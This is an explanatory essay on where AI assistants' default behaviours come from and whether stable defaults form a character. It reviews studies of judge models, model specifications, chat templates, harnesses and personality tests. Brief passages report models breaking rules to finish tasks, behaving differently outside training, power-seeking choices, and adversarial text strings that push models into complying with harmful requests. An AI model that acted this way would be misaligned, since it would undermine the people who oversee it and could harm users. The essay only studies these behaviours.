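Most of these measurements depend on a judge model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that a majority of expert reviewers agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, a kappa of 0.667. This agreement is decent, but the effect of the remaining errors depends on where they occur.

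Errors that affect all models equally make them look more alike. If the judge reversed the correct verdict in 16.7% of cases for every model, any true gap between two models would shrink by a third. Errors that favour one vendor can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two models each behave well 60% of the time. If the judge mistakenly passes 20% of the first model's failures and 10% of the second's, and makes no other errors, the models will score 68% and 64%. The judge would still be right in 94% of cases overall, so high agreement with experts doesn't rule out this kind of bias. To find it, researchers need to report agreement for each model separately.

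In the Claude study, Sonnet 4.6 labelled the responses and was also one of the three models studied. It might readily label warmth in responses like its own, or it might leave that warmth unlabelled because it is normal for Sonnet. Its bias could therefore increase or reduce the measured gap between Sonnet and Opus. The gap between the two Opus models is somewhat more reliable, since neither did the labelling.

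Even with a neutral judge, the origin of the labels would still be a problem. The four axes may transfer to other vendors' models even less well than the original list of values, because they depend on which values appear together in Claude's responses. Warmth and rigor form an axis because Claude tends to express less of one when it expresses more of the other. If a rival's models usually expressed both, they would score near the middle of that axis, as would models that expressed neither. Researchers could avoid this by building the axes from several vendors' responses to the same prompts, or by scoring warmth and rigor separately.

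## Where defaults come from

Opus 4.7's caution could come from the text it was first trained on, from post-training, from the written specification that guided post-training, or from the product around the model. The product includes the system prompt, which contains instructions from the vendor or an app developer that the user usually can't see. Even a perfect measurement of the caution wouldn't show which of these causes it. To find out, someone has to change one of them and keep everything else fixed. That is easy for a system prompt and feasible for a small model's post-training, but only the vendor can do it for the training text of a large commercial model.

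### What models write when nobody sets a topic

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave models almost no prompt. They wrote 36 openings without a topic, such as "Actually," and "Let's break this down.", and some that were only punctuation. Sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download, each generated 16,000 continuations of these openings, or 256,000 in total. A judge model then labelled the topic of each continuation.

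Kwon and Zou also left out the chat template, the fixed markers that show an assistant where the user's message begins and ends. Without them, the model continues the text instead of answering a user.

The four model families wrote about different topics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming in 27.1% of samples and mathematics in 24.6%, while the two topics together made up 22.7% of the output from Alibaba's Qwen and 19.9% from DeepSeek. Meta's Llama wrote the least about programming and mathematics, and more about literature (9.1%), psychology and philosophy. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek wrote about religion in 4.6% of samples, compared with 2.6% for Qwen and almost none for GPT-OSS. This is a clear difference between families, but calling DeepSeek "religious" would be misleading because about 95% of its samples were about other topics.

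The pattern holds up fairly well. Two other judge models matched the original labels only 72% to 75% of the time, but all three judges classified more than half of GPT-OSS's output as programming or mathematics. A simple classifier correctly identified a sample's model family 80.4% of the time. Always guessing Qwen, which supplied seven of the 16 models, would have been right about 44% of the time.

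Even these minimal openings influenced the topic. Phrases such as "This article presents," led to more medicine and biology, while punctuation led to more mathematics and programming.

### Training text or post-training?

Kwon and Zou suggest that Qwen writes exam questions because its developers trained it on many of them. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because all 16 models had already been post-trained. Removing the chat template removes the cue that a user is present, but it doesn't undo that training. For example, 27.8% of the Qwen samples that broke down into repetition contained assistant phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to".

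The source of GPT-OSS's tendency toward mathematics and programming is also unclear. Both GPT-OSS models reason before they answer, and developers often teach this skill in post-training with mathematics and coding problems.

One comparison helps a little. Kwon and Zou measured how much two models' topics differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes of topics and 1 for mixes with nothing in common:

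JS(P, Q) = H((P + Q) ÷ 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) ÷ 2

P and Q are the two models' topic shares, and H is entropy, which measures in bits how evenly the shares are spread. Qwen3-235B comes in a version that reasons at length and a version that doesn't, and the divergence between their topics was 0.07. When Kwon and Zou split the 36 openings in half, the Qwen family's topics in one half diverged from those in the other by an average of 0.056. So the difference in post-training changed the topics only slightly more than a change of openings did, which suggests the topics come mainly from what the two versions share.

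But the versions probably share some post-training as well as their original text. A divergence of 0.07 also isn't negligible. Two models would diverge by that much if one wrote half mathematics and half fiction and the other wrote 80% mathematics and 20% fiction.

Base models, which haven't been through post-training, provide better evidence. Fortier and colleagues found that several of them already had favourite metaphors, so those favourites must predate post-training. Running Kwon and Zou's openings on base models would show whether Qwen's exam questions also predate it.

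### What the chat template changes

When Kwon and Zou put the same openings inside a chat template, the models often asked what the user wanted. A typical reply to "Let's think step by step." was "What would you like to think through step by step?" Only the template had changed, so it must be why the models asked a question instead of writing an essay or a program.

Kwon and Zou attribute the question to post-training, which teaches models to work out what the user wants. That is very likely right, but their comparison doesn't test it because they didn't also give the template to base models.

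Models often guess at missing details instead of asking when a prompt gives them enough to start work, as a request for a dinner plan does. The result doesn't show that assistants usually ask about gaps, because the prompt "Let's think step by step." contains no task, and a question is almost the only sensible reply to it.

The template also makes rival models' answers more alike. Kwon and Zou had 14 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver, as in *Artificial Hivemind*. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. Rival assistants therefore answer alike partly because they are addressed as assistants.

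This is why Kwon and Zou's topic figures don't describe the assistant people use. Someone who types "Actually," into a Qwen app shouldn't expect an exam question, because the app adds the template. Most users also choose the topic themselves and leave open things like tone, length and level of detail, which the experiment didn't measure. The figures also don't show what a model is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of samples, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests.

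### Training a character on purpose

Researchers can study post-training more directly by trying to give a model a new character. *Open Character Training* (2025) sets out a way to do this for 11 personas, using small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The method has three stages:

1. The researchers write a constitution for each persona, describing how it should behave.
2. They generate pairs of answers in which one fits the constitution better, and train the model to make the better one more likely.
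3. They generate texts in which the model reflects on itself, and train the model to imitate them.

This design isolates the effect of post-training well because all the Llama-based personas start from the same model, so consistent differences between them must come from the added training. But the starting models were already trained assistants, so the design shows how training can replace an assistant's defaults better than it shows how the original defaults arose.

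Other experiments show that even narrow training can change a default. Fortier and colleagues' model learned its sandwich metaphor from a handful of examples, and training on harmful medical advice made Kaplan's small Qwen model give worse answers. In Parikh's census, the first stage of post-training made OLMo 3.1's answers much more conventional.

Post-training can create or strengthen a default. Its contribution to any particular default of GPT-6 or Claude is harder to determine, because vendors don't publish copies of these models from before and after each training stage.

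Training sometimes produces defaults that vendors didn't intend. In its account of how it writes its specification, OpenAI says that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the document. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

### What vendors write about gaps

Written specifications are the most visible of the possible causes. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world have begun to publish them. Some give detailed guidance on what a model should do when the user's instructions don't cover a case.

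In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI told the model to make a safe guess where it could, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. When guessing, the model should assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. An agent that can spend money or delete files should be more careful and choose the course that risks the least irreversible harm.

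In one example, the assistant both guesses and asks. A user wants it to book a business trip to London, including flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and local transport. The assistant assumes non-stop flights, proposes a $4,000 limit and asks the user to confirm the whole plan before it books anything. The user can then correct several assumptions by answering one question.

When a model guesses what the average person would want, people with unusual tastes will more often get something they don't want. If several vendors advised their models to guess this way, rival models would also become more alike. This can't fully explain their similarity, since some shared favourites already appear in base models.

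OpenAI has since revised the document more than once, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says the latest version should help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and that the model should understand what people want instead of following their words literally.

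In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviews the changes from an earlier version of the spec. According to Mowshowitz, a model that faces an ambiguous request should now cover all the likely meanings if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also check with the user when it expects they might regret the request. If someone wants to send an angry email, for example, the model can say they might regret it, but should leave the decision to them.

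The new version also covers what the model may use to fill a gap. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who mentioned being pregnant in an earlier chat and now wants an email asking colleagues to change restaurants. The user hasn't said whether to include the pregnancy, and the model should leave it out.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules so that style can depend more on users' preferences. When a user hasn't expressed any, the style depends more on what the model learned in training.

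Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. In theory, this difference matters most when the instructions don't cover a situation. Rules can give a model a procedure, such as guessing, stating the guess, and asking the user when the stakes are high, while a model trained to have a certain character has to work out what someone with that character would do.

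The contrast may be smaller in practice. OpenAI also expects trust in more independent models to depend increasingly on dispositions that rules can't fully capture, and it now organises its document around values. But Mowshowitz thinks the gap between the two documents has, if anything, widened, partly because OpenAI removed passages about loving humanity and being curious.

### Does the document shape the model?

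When a model behaves as one of these documents describes, the vendor may have trained it to follow the document or may have written down what the model already did. The match alone therefore doesn't show that the document explains the behaviour. OpenAI does some of both. It usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so much of the *Model Spec* should match those models whether or not the text influenced them.

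OpenAI's compliance scores have the same problem. The company tests its models with prompts based on the *Model Spec* and uses GPT-5 Thinking to grade the responses. Newer models score higher. OpenAI attributes this mainly to real improvement but acknowledges a small effect from judging older models by more recent policies.

There is also evidence that a model can keep a default after the rule for it is removed. OpenAI used to tell models to show their work before answering difficult calculations. It says its models now learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, so they no longer need the instruction. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that the August revision removed outdated guidance for models that predated reasoning. Someone who read only the current document could wrongly conclude that OpenAI has no view on showing work. Zhang and colleagues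 found that OpenAI's models often disagree with each other, even though the company wants them all to follow one document.

A better test would measure a vendor's models before and after the vendor adopts a new document. Microsoft, which published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026, may offer that chance. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the company had not yet used the draft in training but plans for a revision to guide development from 2027. Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Researchers could record how often Microsoft's current models break rules to finish a job, then repeat the test on later models. Other changes in training would also affect the results, but rival vendors' models could serve as a rough control.

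### The same model in different products

Two people can use what looks like the same model and get different defaults. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an announcement that OpenAI was making GPT-6 more concise and less flattering in ChatGPT for people on the Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. A free user who asks for comments on a poem may therefore get shorter, less flattering comments than a Plus user who types the same words.

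That doesn't isolate the effect of the system prompt, because OpenAI may have changed the model itself. It does mean that a study of "GPT-6 in ChatGPT" has to name the plan as well as the date. The announcement came on the same day as the new *Model Spec*, so a researcher who compared free answers from before and after that day could easily attribute an effect of the update to the *Model Spec*. Comparing answers from paid accounts as well would help separate the two effects.

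Ong argues in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* that system prompts have little to do with which tools coding agents pick. The published prompts for Claude Code and Codex don't name any frameworks. Claude Code's prompt tells the model to follow the project's existing conventions and never to assume that a library is available. A new project has no conventions to follow, so Ong concludes that the model falls back on whatever was common in its training text.

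The first part of this argument is convincing, since a prompt that doesn't mention Stripe or Vercel can't directly instruct Claude Code to choose them. But a prompt can influence choices without naming a product. For example, an instruction never to assume that a library is available might make an agent more likely to write its own code. Deleting that instruction and running the same requests again would test this.

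Ong's evidence that defaults come from training text is weaker. He points out that most rewordings led Claude Code to the same tool, and concludes that the training distribution must determine the choice. But this shows only that the user's wording has a limited effect. Post-training or the system prompt could produce the same stability, since neither depends on how the user phrases the request.

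He also says Opus 4.6 chooses Drizzle more often than the older Prisma because developers now write more about Drizzle. The change between Claude models suggests that something in the model matters, but Ong didn't measure how often either tool appears in the training text. It's also hard to see how popularity in that text could be the only factor, since Claude Code never chose Redux.

Other parts of the product can also affect defaults. Codex's cloud environment comes with TypeScript and several Python tools installed and has no network access while code runs, so an agent there may choose an installed tool because it can't download another. Ong considers this likely but says he hasn't isolated the effect. Developers can also settle choices that the user's prompt leaves open by putting instructions such as "Use Zustand for state" in a project file. OpenAI's prompting guide for GPT-5 suggests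 a full set of tools for websites.

### Why the causes are hard to add up

*AM-Bench* provides clearer evidence about products because it ran the same models in different harnesses. Choosing NullClaw over OpenClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of asking for clarification by 44.3 percentage points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.9. The average effect, a rise of 17.7 points, is a poor guide to either model. Because the harness's effect depends on the model, no fixed share of a default can be attributed to the model or to the harness.

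The other causes probably interact too. A chat template affects an assistant partly because the model was trained to respond to it, and a specification affects a model only if the vendor uses it in training or puts it in the prompt. It may therefore not make sense to attribute a default to the model or the product alone.

Some of these causal claims are much better supported than others. Controlled comparisons show that templates and harnesses can change defaults, and that post-training can do so in small open models. Base models already have favourites, which shows that some defaults begin with the original training, but claims about which texts produce them are mostly inference. The claim that vendors' written specifications influence their commercial models is also an inference, although it would be surprising if they had no effect, since vendors say they train towards them.

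## Do stable defaults amount to a character?

Some defaults last, whatever their cause. Claude Code keeps choosing GitHub Actions, and Opus 4.7's answers are on average more cautious than Sonnet 4.6's. People who use several assistants often call one model careful and another bold. They are treating the defaults as signs of a character, a lasting set of dispositions that shows across situations and helps predict new behaviour. Whether models have a character depends partly on how strictly we define the word.

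In its weakest sense, a character is a recognisable pattern, like handwriting. Rival models clearly have this, since Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which model wrote a response 97.1% of the time. But a pattern like this can identify a model without showing whether it has traits such as trustworthiness.

A stricter sense of character requires consistency across situations. If model A plans safe dinners, it should also be careful with medical questions and with other people's files. An even stricter sense requires that the pattern let someone predict what the model will do in an untested situation. This is harder than finding consistency afterwards, because anyone who looks through enough behaviour will find some traits that match by chance.

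The most demanding sense of "character" comes from ethics, where a person of good character acts for reasons. A considerate host drops the hazelnut butter on learning that a guest is allergic, but keeps the chilli when another guest sneers at it. A model with this kind of character would change its answer when the user supplies a relevant fact and keep it when the user merely pushes. Stability alone isn't enough, because a model that kept recommending hazelnuts whatever the user said would be stable but have no judgement.

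### The same dispute about people

Psychologists spent decades arguing about whether people have characters in these stricter senses. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed studies of traits such as honesty and found that measures of a trait rarely correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variance, so knowing that someone was honest in one setting did little to predict what they would do in another.

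Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of anybody. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Any two days were usually only weakly related, but averages over about two weeks were often strongly related to each other. The standard formula for this effect is

correlation between averages = n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two single occasions and n is the number of occasions in each average. If r is 0.25, averaging 12 days gives 3 ÷ 3.75, or 0.8.

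The small differences between Claude models fit this account well. Which of three models is used explains about 3% of the variance in caution between conversations, so r is about 0.03. The correlation between two averages of 100 conversations each is 3 ÷ 3.97, or 0.76, and with 1,000 conversations each it is 0.97. The difference is therefore stable, but it is a weak disposition by human standards. Reaching a correlation of 0.8 takes about 130 conversations, compared with 12 days in the example where r is 0.25.

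Mischel and Philip Peake replied in 1982 that averaging many occasions of the same kind shows only that behaviour persists. In their study of college students, conscientiousness in one kind of situation was fairly stable over time but only weakly related to conscientiousness in another. Averaging can't strengthen that underlying relationship. If, across many models, true average caution in coding correlates at 0.4 with true average caution in medical advice, collecting more conversations will move the observed correlation towards 0.4 but not beyond it.

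Most psychologists now accept a compromise. As *Personas Are Not People* (2026) explains, most of the variation in trait-related behaviour is within each person, from one moment to the next, and a later theory treats a trait as a spread of momentary states around a stable level. The paper writes behaviour as

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

where τ is the person's stable level, s(X) is the response to the situation and ε is noise. A sociable person on this view is often quiet, but is talkative more often than other people are.

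The philosopher John Doris drew a harsher conclusion in *Lack of Character* (2002), relying on experiments in which trivial circumstances changed how people treated each other. In one, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a hurry. Doris argued that few people have broad virtues such as compassion, since a compassionate person should help even when late. He accepted that people can have narrow traits, such as being brave at sea with their friends. Some defaults of models look like these narrow traits. DeepSeek V4 Pro often asks for clarification in the NullClaw harness but hardly ever in another, so calling it "inquisitive" would be misleading without adding "in NullClaw".

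### Are models consistent across tasks?

Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, applied a version of Epstein's test to AI agents. They gathered 345,667 records of agents at work and analysed a sample of 27,803, covering 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 kinds of task. From each record they extracted up to 318 features of what the agent did and how it wrote. A feature counted as trait-like only if it met three conditions:

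- Two random halves of a model's runs on the same task gave similar averages (a corrected correlation of at least 0.7).
- Differences between models on one task tended to reappear on others (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- The model accounted for at least 10% of the variance that remained after removing the effects of task and harness.

Of the 318 features, 79 passed. They fell into six groups, which the researchers named planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3 were the most planful, and GPT-5.1 was the least.

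This is good evidence that models have some dispositions that carry over between tasks, even after allowing for the harness. It is also evidence that most of what agents do doesn't carry over, since three-quarters of the features failed. The bar of 0.3 was fairly low for averages over many runs, given that Mischel thought 0.3 was disappointing even for single acts. The features' names can also mislead. "Responsible" summarises the words that agents use, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent will look after your files.

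The traits also changed between generations. Newer models scored as more planful but less responsible and less energetic. If a character has to persist across version updates, these profiles are closer to descriptions of a single release than of a character.

The setting matters in written work as well. Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models on 11 traits, such as fear and surprise, in five settings. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed across settings, with 0 meaning no agreement and 1 meaning identical rankings. It ranged from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise and averaged 0.66. Interactions between model and setting accounted for 19.8% of the variance in average trait scores. A model that expresses more fear than its rivals in one setting may therefore express less than they do in another.

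An interaction like this can be part of a character. Someone who is always relaxed with friends and tense with strangers is behaving consistently. Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, argues that individuality consists largely of such patterns. He had ten models rate a large set of words repeatedly, then separated each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings from its particular reactions to particular words. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. A stable pattern like this is a real fact about a model, but it makes the model harder to predict. If a model is reliably cautious about medicine and bold about careers, someone who has seen only its career advice will wrongly expect its medical advice to be bold too.

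Chiu and colleagues found more stable value rankings. They inferred a ranking from a model's choices in each of five contexts, then measured how closely the rankings agreed on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.762 and GPT-4o scored 0.692. But the contexts were subjects such as healthcare and education, and every question was a dilemma with two options. Changing the subject is probably a milder test of stability than switching from dilemmas to ordinary work.

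### Training, role play or a selected persona

People who think models have something like a character disagree about what it is, and their accounts lead to different expectations when the context changes.

Anthropic's essay *Claude's Character* (2024) explains that the company trained Claude 3 towards character traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 compares Claude to an actor, who can change tone and style for a part while keeping the same underlying values and personality. On this account, a change of context should change how Claude answers but not its priorities. This is Anthropic's aim, however, and a model can fall short of it.

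*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) also uses a theatrical comparison but draws nearly the opposite lesson. It argues that a language model continues a text in whatever way best fits what came before. If the text introduces a helpful assistant, the most likely continuation is what a helpful assistant would write. On this view, the model is more like a performer in improvised theatre than an actor who has studied one part, because many characters remain possible until the conversation rules them out.

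Their best illustration is the game of 20 questions. A person settles on an object before the first question, but a model need not have settled on one at all. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think the model's role works the same way. The conversation can extend or overwrite the opening description of the character, so the character can change too, and the model has no true voice underneath it.

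Earlier work describing language models as simulators of characters was mainly about base models, and came before most of the post-training that shapes current assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to those assistants. It proposes that a model learns from its original training text to simulate many characters, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. It compares the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. On this account, it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's preferences, even if it is a mistake to talk about the model's.

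The persona account therefore overlaps with the training account. Marks and colleagues suggest that Claude's constitution supplies a new kind of character for post-training to draw out. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's short introduction to the idea, also says that training explains some of Claude's human-like behaviour. The two accounts differ on how much of the character was there before post-training.

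Suppose a user spends an hour writing a pirate story with model A, which normally plans safe dinners, and then asks it to plan the dinner for six. If training has given the model a settled character, the menu may arrive in pirate slang but should still be safe. If it is all role play, the model may keep acting as the pirate and not ask about allergies. On the persona account, the result would fall somewhere in between, because the Assistant is a strong default but the story could pull the model towards another character. Marks and colleagues cite a finding of this kind, in which emotional conversations moved models' internal activity away from a region associated with the Assistant, and the models behaved less like an assistant.

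This makes the persona account the easiest of the three to reconcile with the evidence and the hardest to refute. It can fit either a steady model or a drifting one unless its supporters predict how much drift a given context should cause. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

### A test of the persona account

The persona account makes a more definite prediction about training. According to Marks and colleagues, training a model on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. If that's right, training one trait into a model should also change others, much as traits go together in people.

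In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 traits and three open models. They used instructions, examples or training to push a model towards one trait at a time, and measured how the other traits changed. The others typically moved about a quarter as much as the target. The table gives the rank correlations between several forecasts and the side effects of training on sample answers.

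| Forecast based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |

So human psychology helps only modestly, and some of its failures are striking. Training for cooperation lowered agreeableness and raised compliance with harmful requests, while training for virtue ethics raised spitefulness.

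The side effects of training also depended on the method. Those of rewarding a trait through reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those of training on sample answers. Hunter and colleagues think this challenges the strong form of the persona account, under which the same trait should imply the same sort of character however the model acquires it. A defender could reply that the two methods reward different answers and so imply different characters. That may be true, but the account is then less useful for forecasting, because forecasters would have to know the implied character in each case.

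The more basic idea that models contain something trait-like has better support. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) found internal features in one small model that were more active for descriptions of agreeable behaviour, for example, than for descriptions of disagreeable behaviour. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the model's advice across a separate set of situations. So a single internal change can affect behaviour in many situations, but the experiment doesn't show that the features stay at a stable strength when nobody adjusts them.

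### Personality questionnaires

The easiest way to look for a character is to ask the model about itself. Researchers have given models many of the questionnaires that psychologists use on people, most often those that measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study in which Körner, Osterholz and Egloff (2026) questioned seven models ten times each in German and compared them with 70 people. Each model gave much the same profile each time, and the models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. This could be a character, or it could be what any assistant trained to be pleasant would write about itself.

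Answers can also agree between questionnaires. A team from Cambridge and Google DeepMind tested 18 models, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025). Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* says the team used a 300-question test and a shorter one, and checked whether a model's extraversion score on one matched its extraversion score on the other more closely than it matched its scores for other traits. A model that answered at random would fail this check. But both tests rely on self-description, so passing shows only that a model describes itself consistently.

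Stability across languages is weaker. In a study in *Royal Society Open Science* (2026), five models from early 2025 took a 60-item Big Five test in English and Chinese, 30 times in each language. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* lists them as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat, which also took the test in French. GPT-4o scored 4.74 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.38 in English and 4.81 in Chinese.

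GPT-4o was therefore more open than the other model in English, by 0.36 points, but less open in Chinese, by 0.78. Translation alone is an unlikely explanation, because a translation that made the Chinese questions easier to agree with would be expected to shift both models' scores in the same direction. Which model is more open depends on the language, even though thirty runs make each average precise.

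### Do the answers match the behaviour?

Whether a model acts as it describes itself matters more to users. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the Big Five test and a self-control questionnaire, then had them do tasks adapted from psychology. One was a card game in which flipping more cards brings more reward and more risk. Others measured stereotyping, overconfidence and whether the model gave in to a user's opinion.

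Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better, and Qwen3-235B reached 82%, but most models did no better than chance.

Similarly, instructing a model to be agreeable strongly raised the agreeableness it reported but barely changed how often it gave in to users. Han and colleagues also found that post-training made self-reports more stable, with about 40% less variability on the Big Five. So training can make a model's account of itself more consistent without making that account a better guide to what the model does.

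Two things limit this result. It assumes that traits should affect models as they affect people, but a questionnaire could still be useful if extraverted models were reliably *less* inclined to take risks. Also, the analysis for each individual model compared runs of that model under different system prompts and sampling settings, so it tests whether GPT-4o takes more risks in the runs where it reports more extraversion, not whether it differs from its rivals in the way their questionnaire scores would predict.

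Fish and colleagues compared models and found that those with bolder questionnaire answers tended to give riskier advice. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the six behavioural factors had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 with self-reported Big Five scores. Even extraversion and "energetic", which sound like the same trait, correlated at just 0.07. The difference may be that Fish and colleagues asked about risk and then tested risk, whereas the Big Five are broad and Zhao and colleagues' factors describe how agents work. A narrow question about a specific behaviour probably predicts it better than a general personality test does.

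The values a model states can also differ from those its choices imply. In Chiu and colleagues' study, the correlation between stated value rankings and those inferred from choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the values each model ranked higher tended, weakly, to rank lower in its choices.

### Do value rankings predict conduct?

Chiu and colleagues hoped that value rankings could warn early of risky behaviour. In their own dilemmas, choices that favoured truthfulness were much less likely to involve seeking power. This isn't a strong test, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled both the values and the risks for the same actions.

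Chiu and colleagues' better test used HarmBench, a separate benchmark that measures whether models resist harmful requests about topics such as cybercrime and biological weapons. For 28 models with published HarmBench scores, they checked whether the rating of each value correlated with a safer score. The correlation was significant for six of the 16 values.

| Value | Correlation with a safer score |
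|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

This is evidence that choices in one kind of test help predict choices in another. If none of the values mattered, we'd expect about one significant result from 16 tests. Still, the individual correlations are shaky. A standard correction for testing 16 values would require a correlation of about 0.54, and only sustainability passes. The 28 models also include several sizes from the same families, so they aren't 28 independent cases.

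The correlations describe models whose scores were already known, and forecasting a new model's score is harder. They may also arise because vendors that train their models heavily to refuse harmful requests also train them to protect personal data. Privacy and safety would then be correlated without either causing the other.

Models that ranked care higher tended to score as less safe. Someone told only that a model prioritizes care would probably have guessed the opposite, so the name of a value can be misleading.

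### Reasons and pressure

There is much less evidence on the most demanding sense of character. Han and colleagues' test of whether models give in to users comes close to measuring it. A model answered a moral dilemma, then saw the same dilemma preceded by a user's contrary opinion, and the researchers recorded whether its answer changed. But these dilemmas had no correct answer, and giving some weight to another person's view isn't always a fault. To separate judgement from weakness, a test would need to give the model a good reason in some runs and an equally forceful but empty one in others. A model of good character would shift its answer a lot in response to the good reason and little in response to the empty one.

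One result from Chiu and colleagues looks like sensitivity to reasons. Across ten models, justice ranked 6.9 places higher on average when the outcome affected humans than when it affected other AI systems, and privacy ranked 5.9 places higher. Many people would say a human's privacy matters more than a chatbot's, so the difference may be reasonable. But truthfulness ranked 3.8 places lower when humans were affected, which is harder to defend.

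Models also respond to things that aren't reasons. Researchers have found nearly nonsensical strings of text that make some models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues regard these as faults in how the model portrays the Assistant, much as a drunk author might write a character badly, but the faults still affect people who rely on the model.

If having a character required never yielding to pressure, very few people would have one, so it would be unfair to hold models to that standard. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, on which Han and colleagues based their test, people often agreed with a group that was obviously wrong about the length of a line.

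### Predicting one domain from another

The most useful test of character would be whether a model's defaults in one domain predict its choices in another. For example, a researcher could measure how often each of many coding agents takes an irreversible step without asking. Before seeing any dinner plans, the researcher would then predict from these rates how often each of the same models will plan a dinner without mentioning allergies.

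They would also have to beat a simple rival: a forecast that every model will do whatever the average model does. Suppose 90% of models mention allergies. Guessing "yes" for all of them is right 90% of the time, so a forecast based on individual characters that is right 85% of the time sounds impressive but is worse than knowing nothing about the individual model. For forecasts of rates, the comparison can be written as

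skill = 1 − (mean squared error of the individual forecasts ÷ mean squared error of the average-model forecast)

If the average-model forecast is typically off by 10 percentage points and the individual forecasts by 8, the skill is 1 − 8²/10², or 0.36. A score of zero means that using the individual defaults did not improve the forecast, and a negative score means that it made the forecast worse.

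It will probably be hard to predict a model's defaults better than by assuming it behaves like the average model. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten providers chose tasks that they then had to carry out. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks. Hunter and colleagues studied changes from training instead of defaults, but their results support the same conclusion. The best predictor of how one model would change was how the same training changed other models.

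Nobody seems to have published a full test of whether a model's ordinary defaults in one domain predict its choices in an unrelated domain better than the average model's choices do. Several studies have tested parts of this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) has the closest design. It summarises a model's decisions with a hidden variable and uses that variable to predict other decisions. For highly capable models, the variable explained 60% to 90% of the variance in new cases of the same kind as those used to fit it. In a harder test, the researchers fit the variable on two domains and tested it on a third. But the study is mainly about whether models act on consistent beliefs. A model could act on the same estimate of a risk everywhere and still have no settled view about how much risk is acceptable, which is what a user's prompt usually leaves open.

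Fish and colleagues come closest to showing that a model's behavior in one setting predicts its behavior in another. They found a link between models' questionnaire answers and their advice, but choices between lotteries didn't predict the advice. The success was therefore modest and depended on which setting the researchers started from.

The methods for a full test already exist in research on people. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a language model to read a person's choices in one psychological task, trial by trial, and predict the same person's choices in another. Researchers could replace the people with AI models and keep most of the design. A third forecast, based on the average of the vendor's other models, would show whether any character they found is shared across the vendor's models or specific to one release.
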